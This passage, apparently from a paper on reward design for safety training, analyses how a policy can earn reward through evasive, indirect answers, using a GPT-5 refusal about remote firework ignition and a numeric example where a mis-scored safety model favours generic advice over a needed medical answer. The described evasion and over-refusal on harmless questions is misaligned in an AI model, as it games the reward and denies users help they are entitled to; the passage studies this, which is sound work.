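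Rewarding indirect helpfulness gives a policy a new way to earn reward without answering. In one sample, GPT-5 declined to give the electrical values for igniting fireworks from a distance, listed safety standards, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. This may be appropriate for a dangerous request, but the same kind of response to a harmless question would be a longer version of a bland, evasive answer. The helpfulness model has to distinguish these cases because it combines direct and indirect help in a single score.

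Errors in the safety score can still push the policy toward evasion. Suppose a frank answer to a harmless medical question scores 1 for helpfulness, but the safety model mistakenly gives it 0.7. General advice to consult reliable sources, scoring 0.75 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, would then get a higher reward than the answer the user needed.
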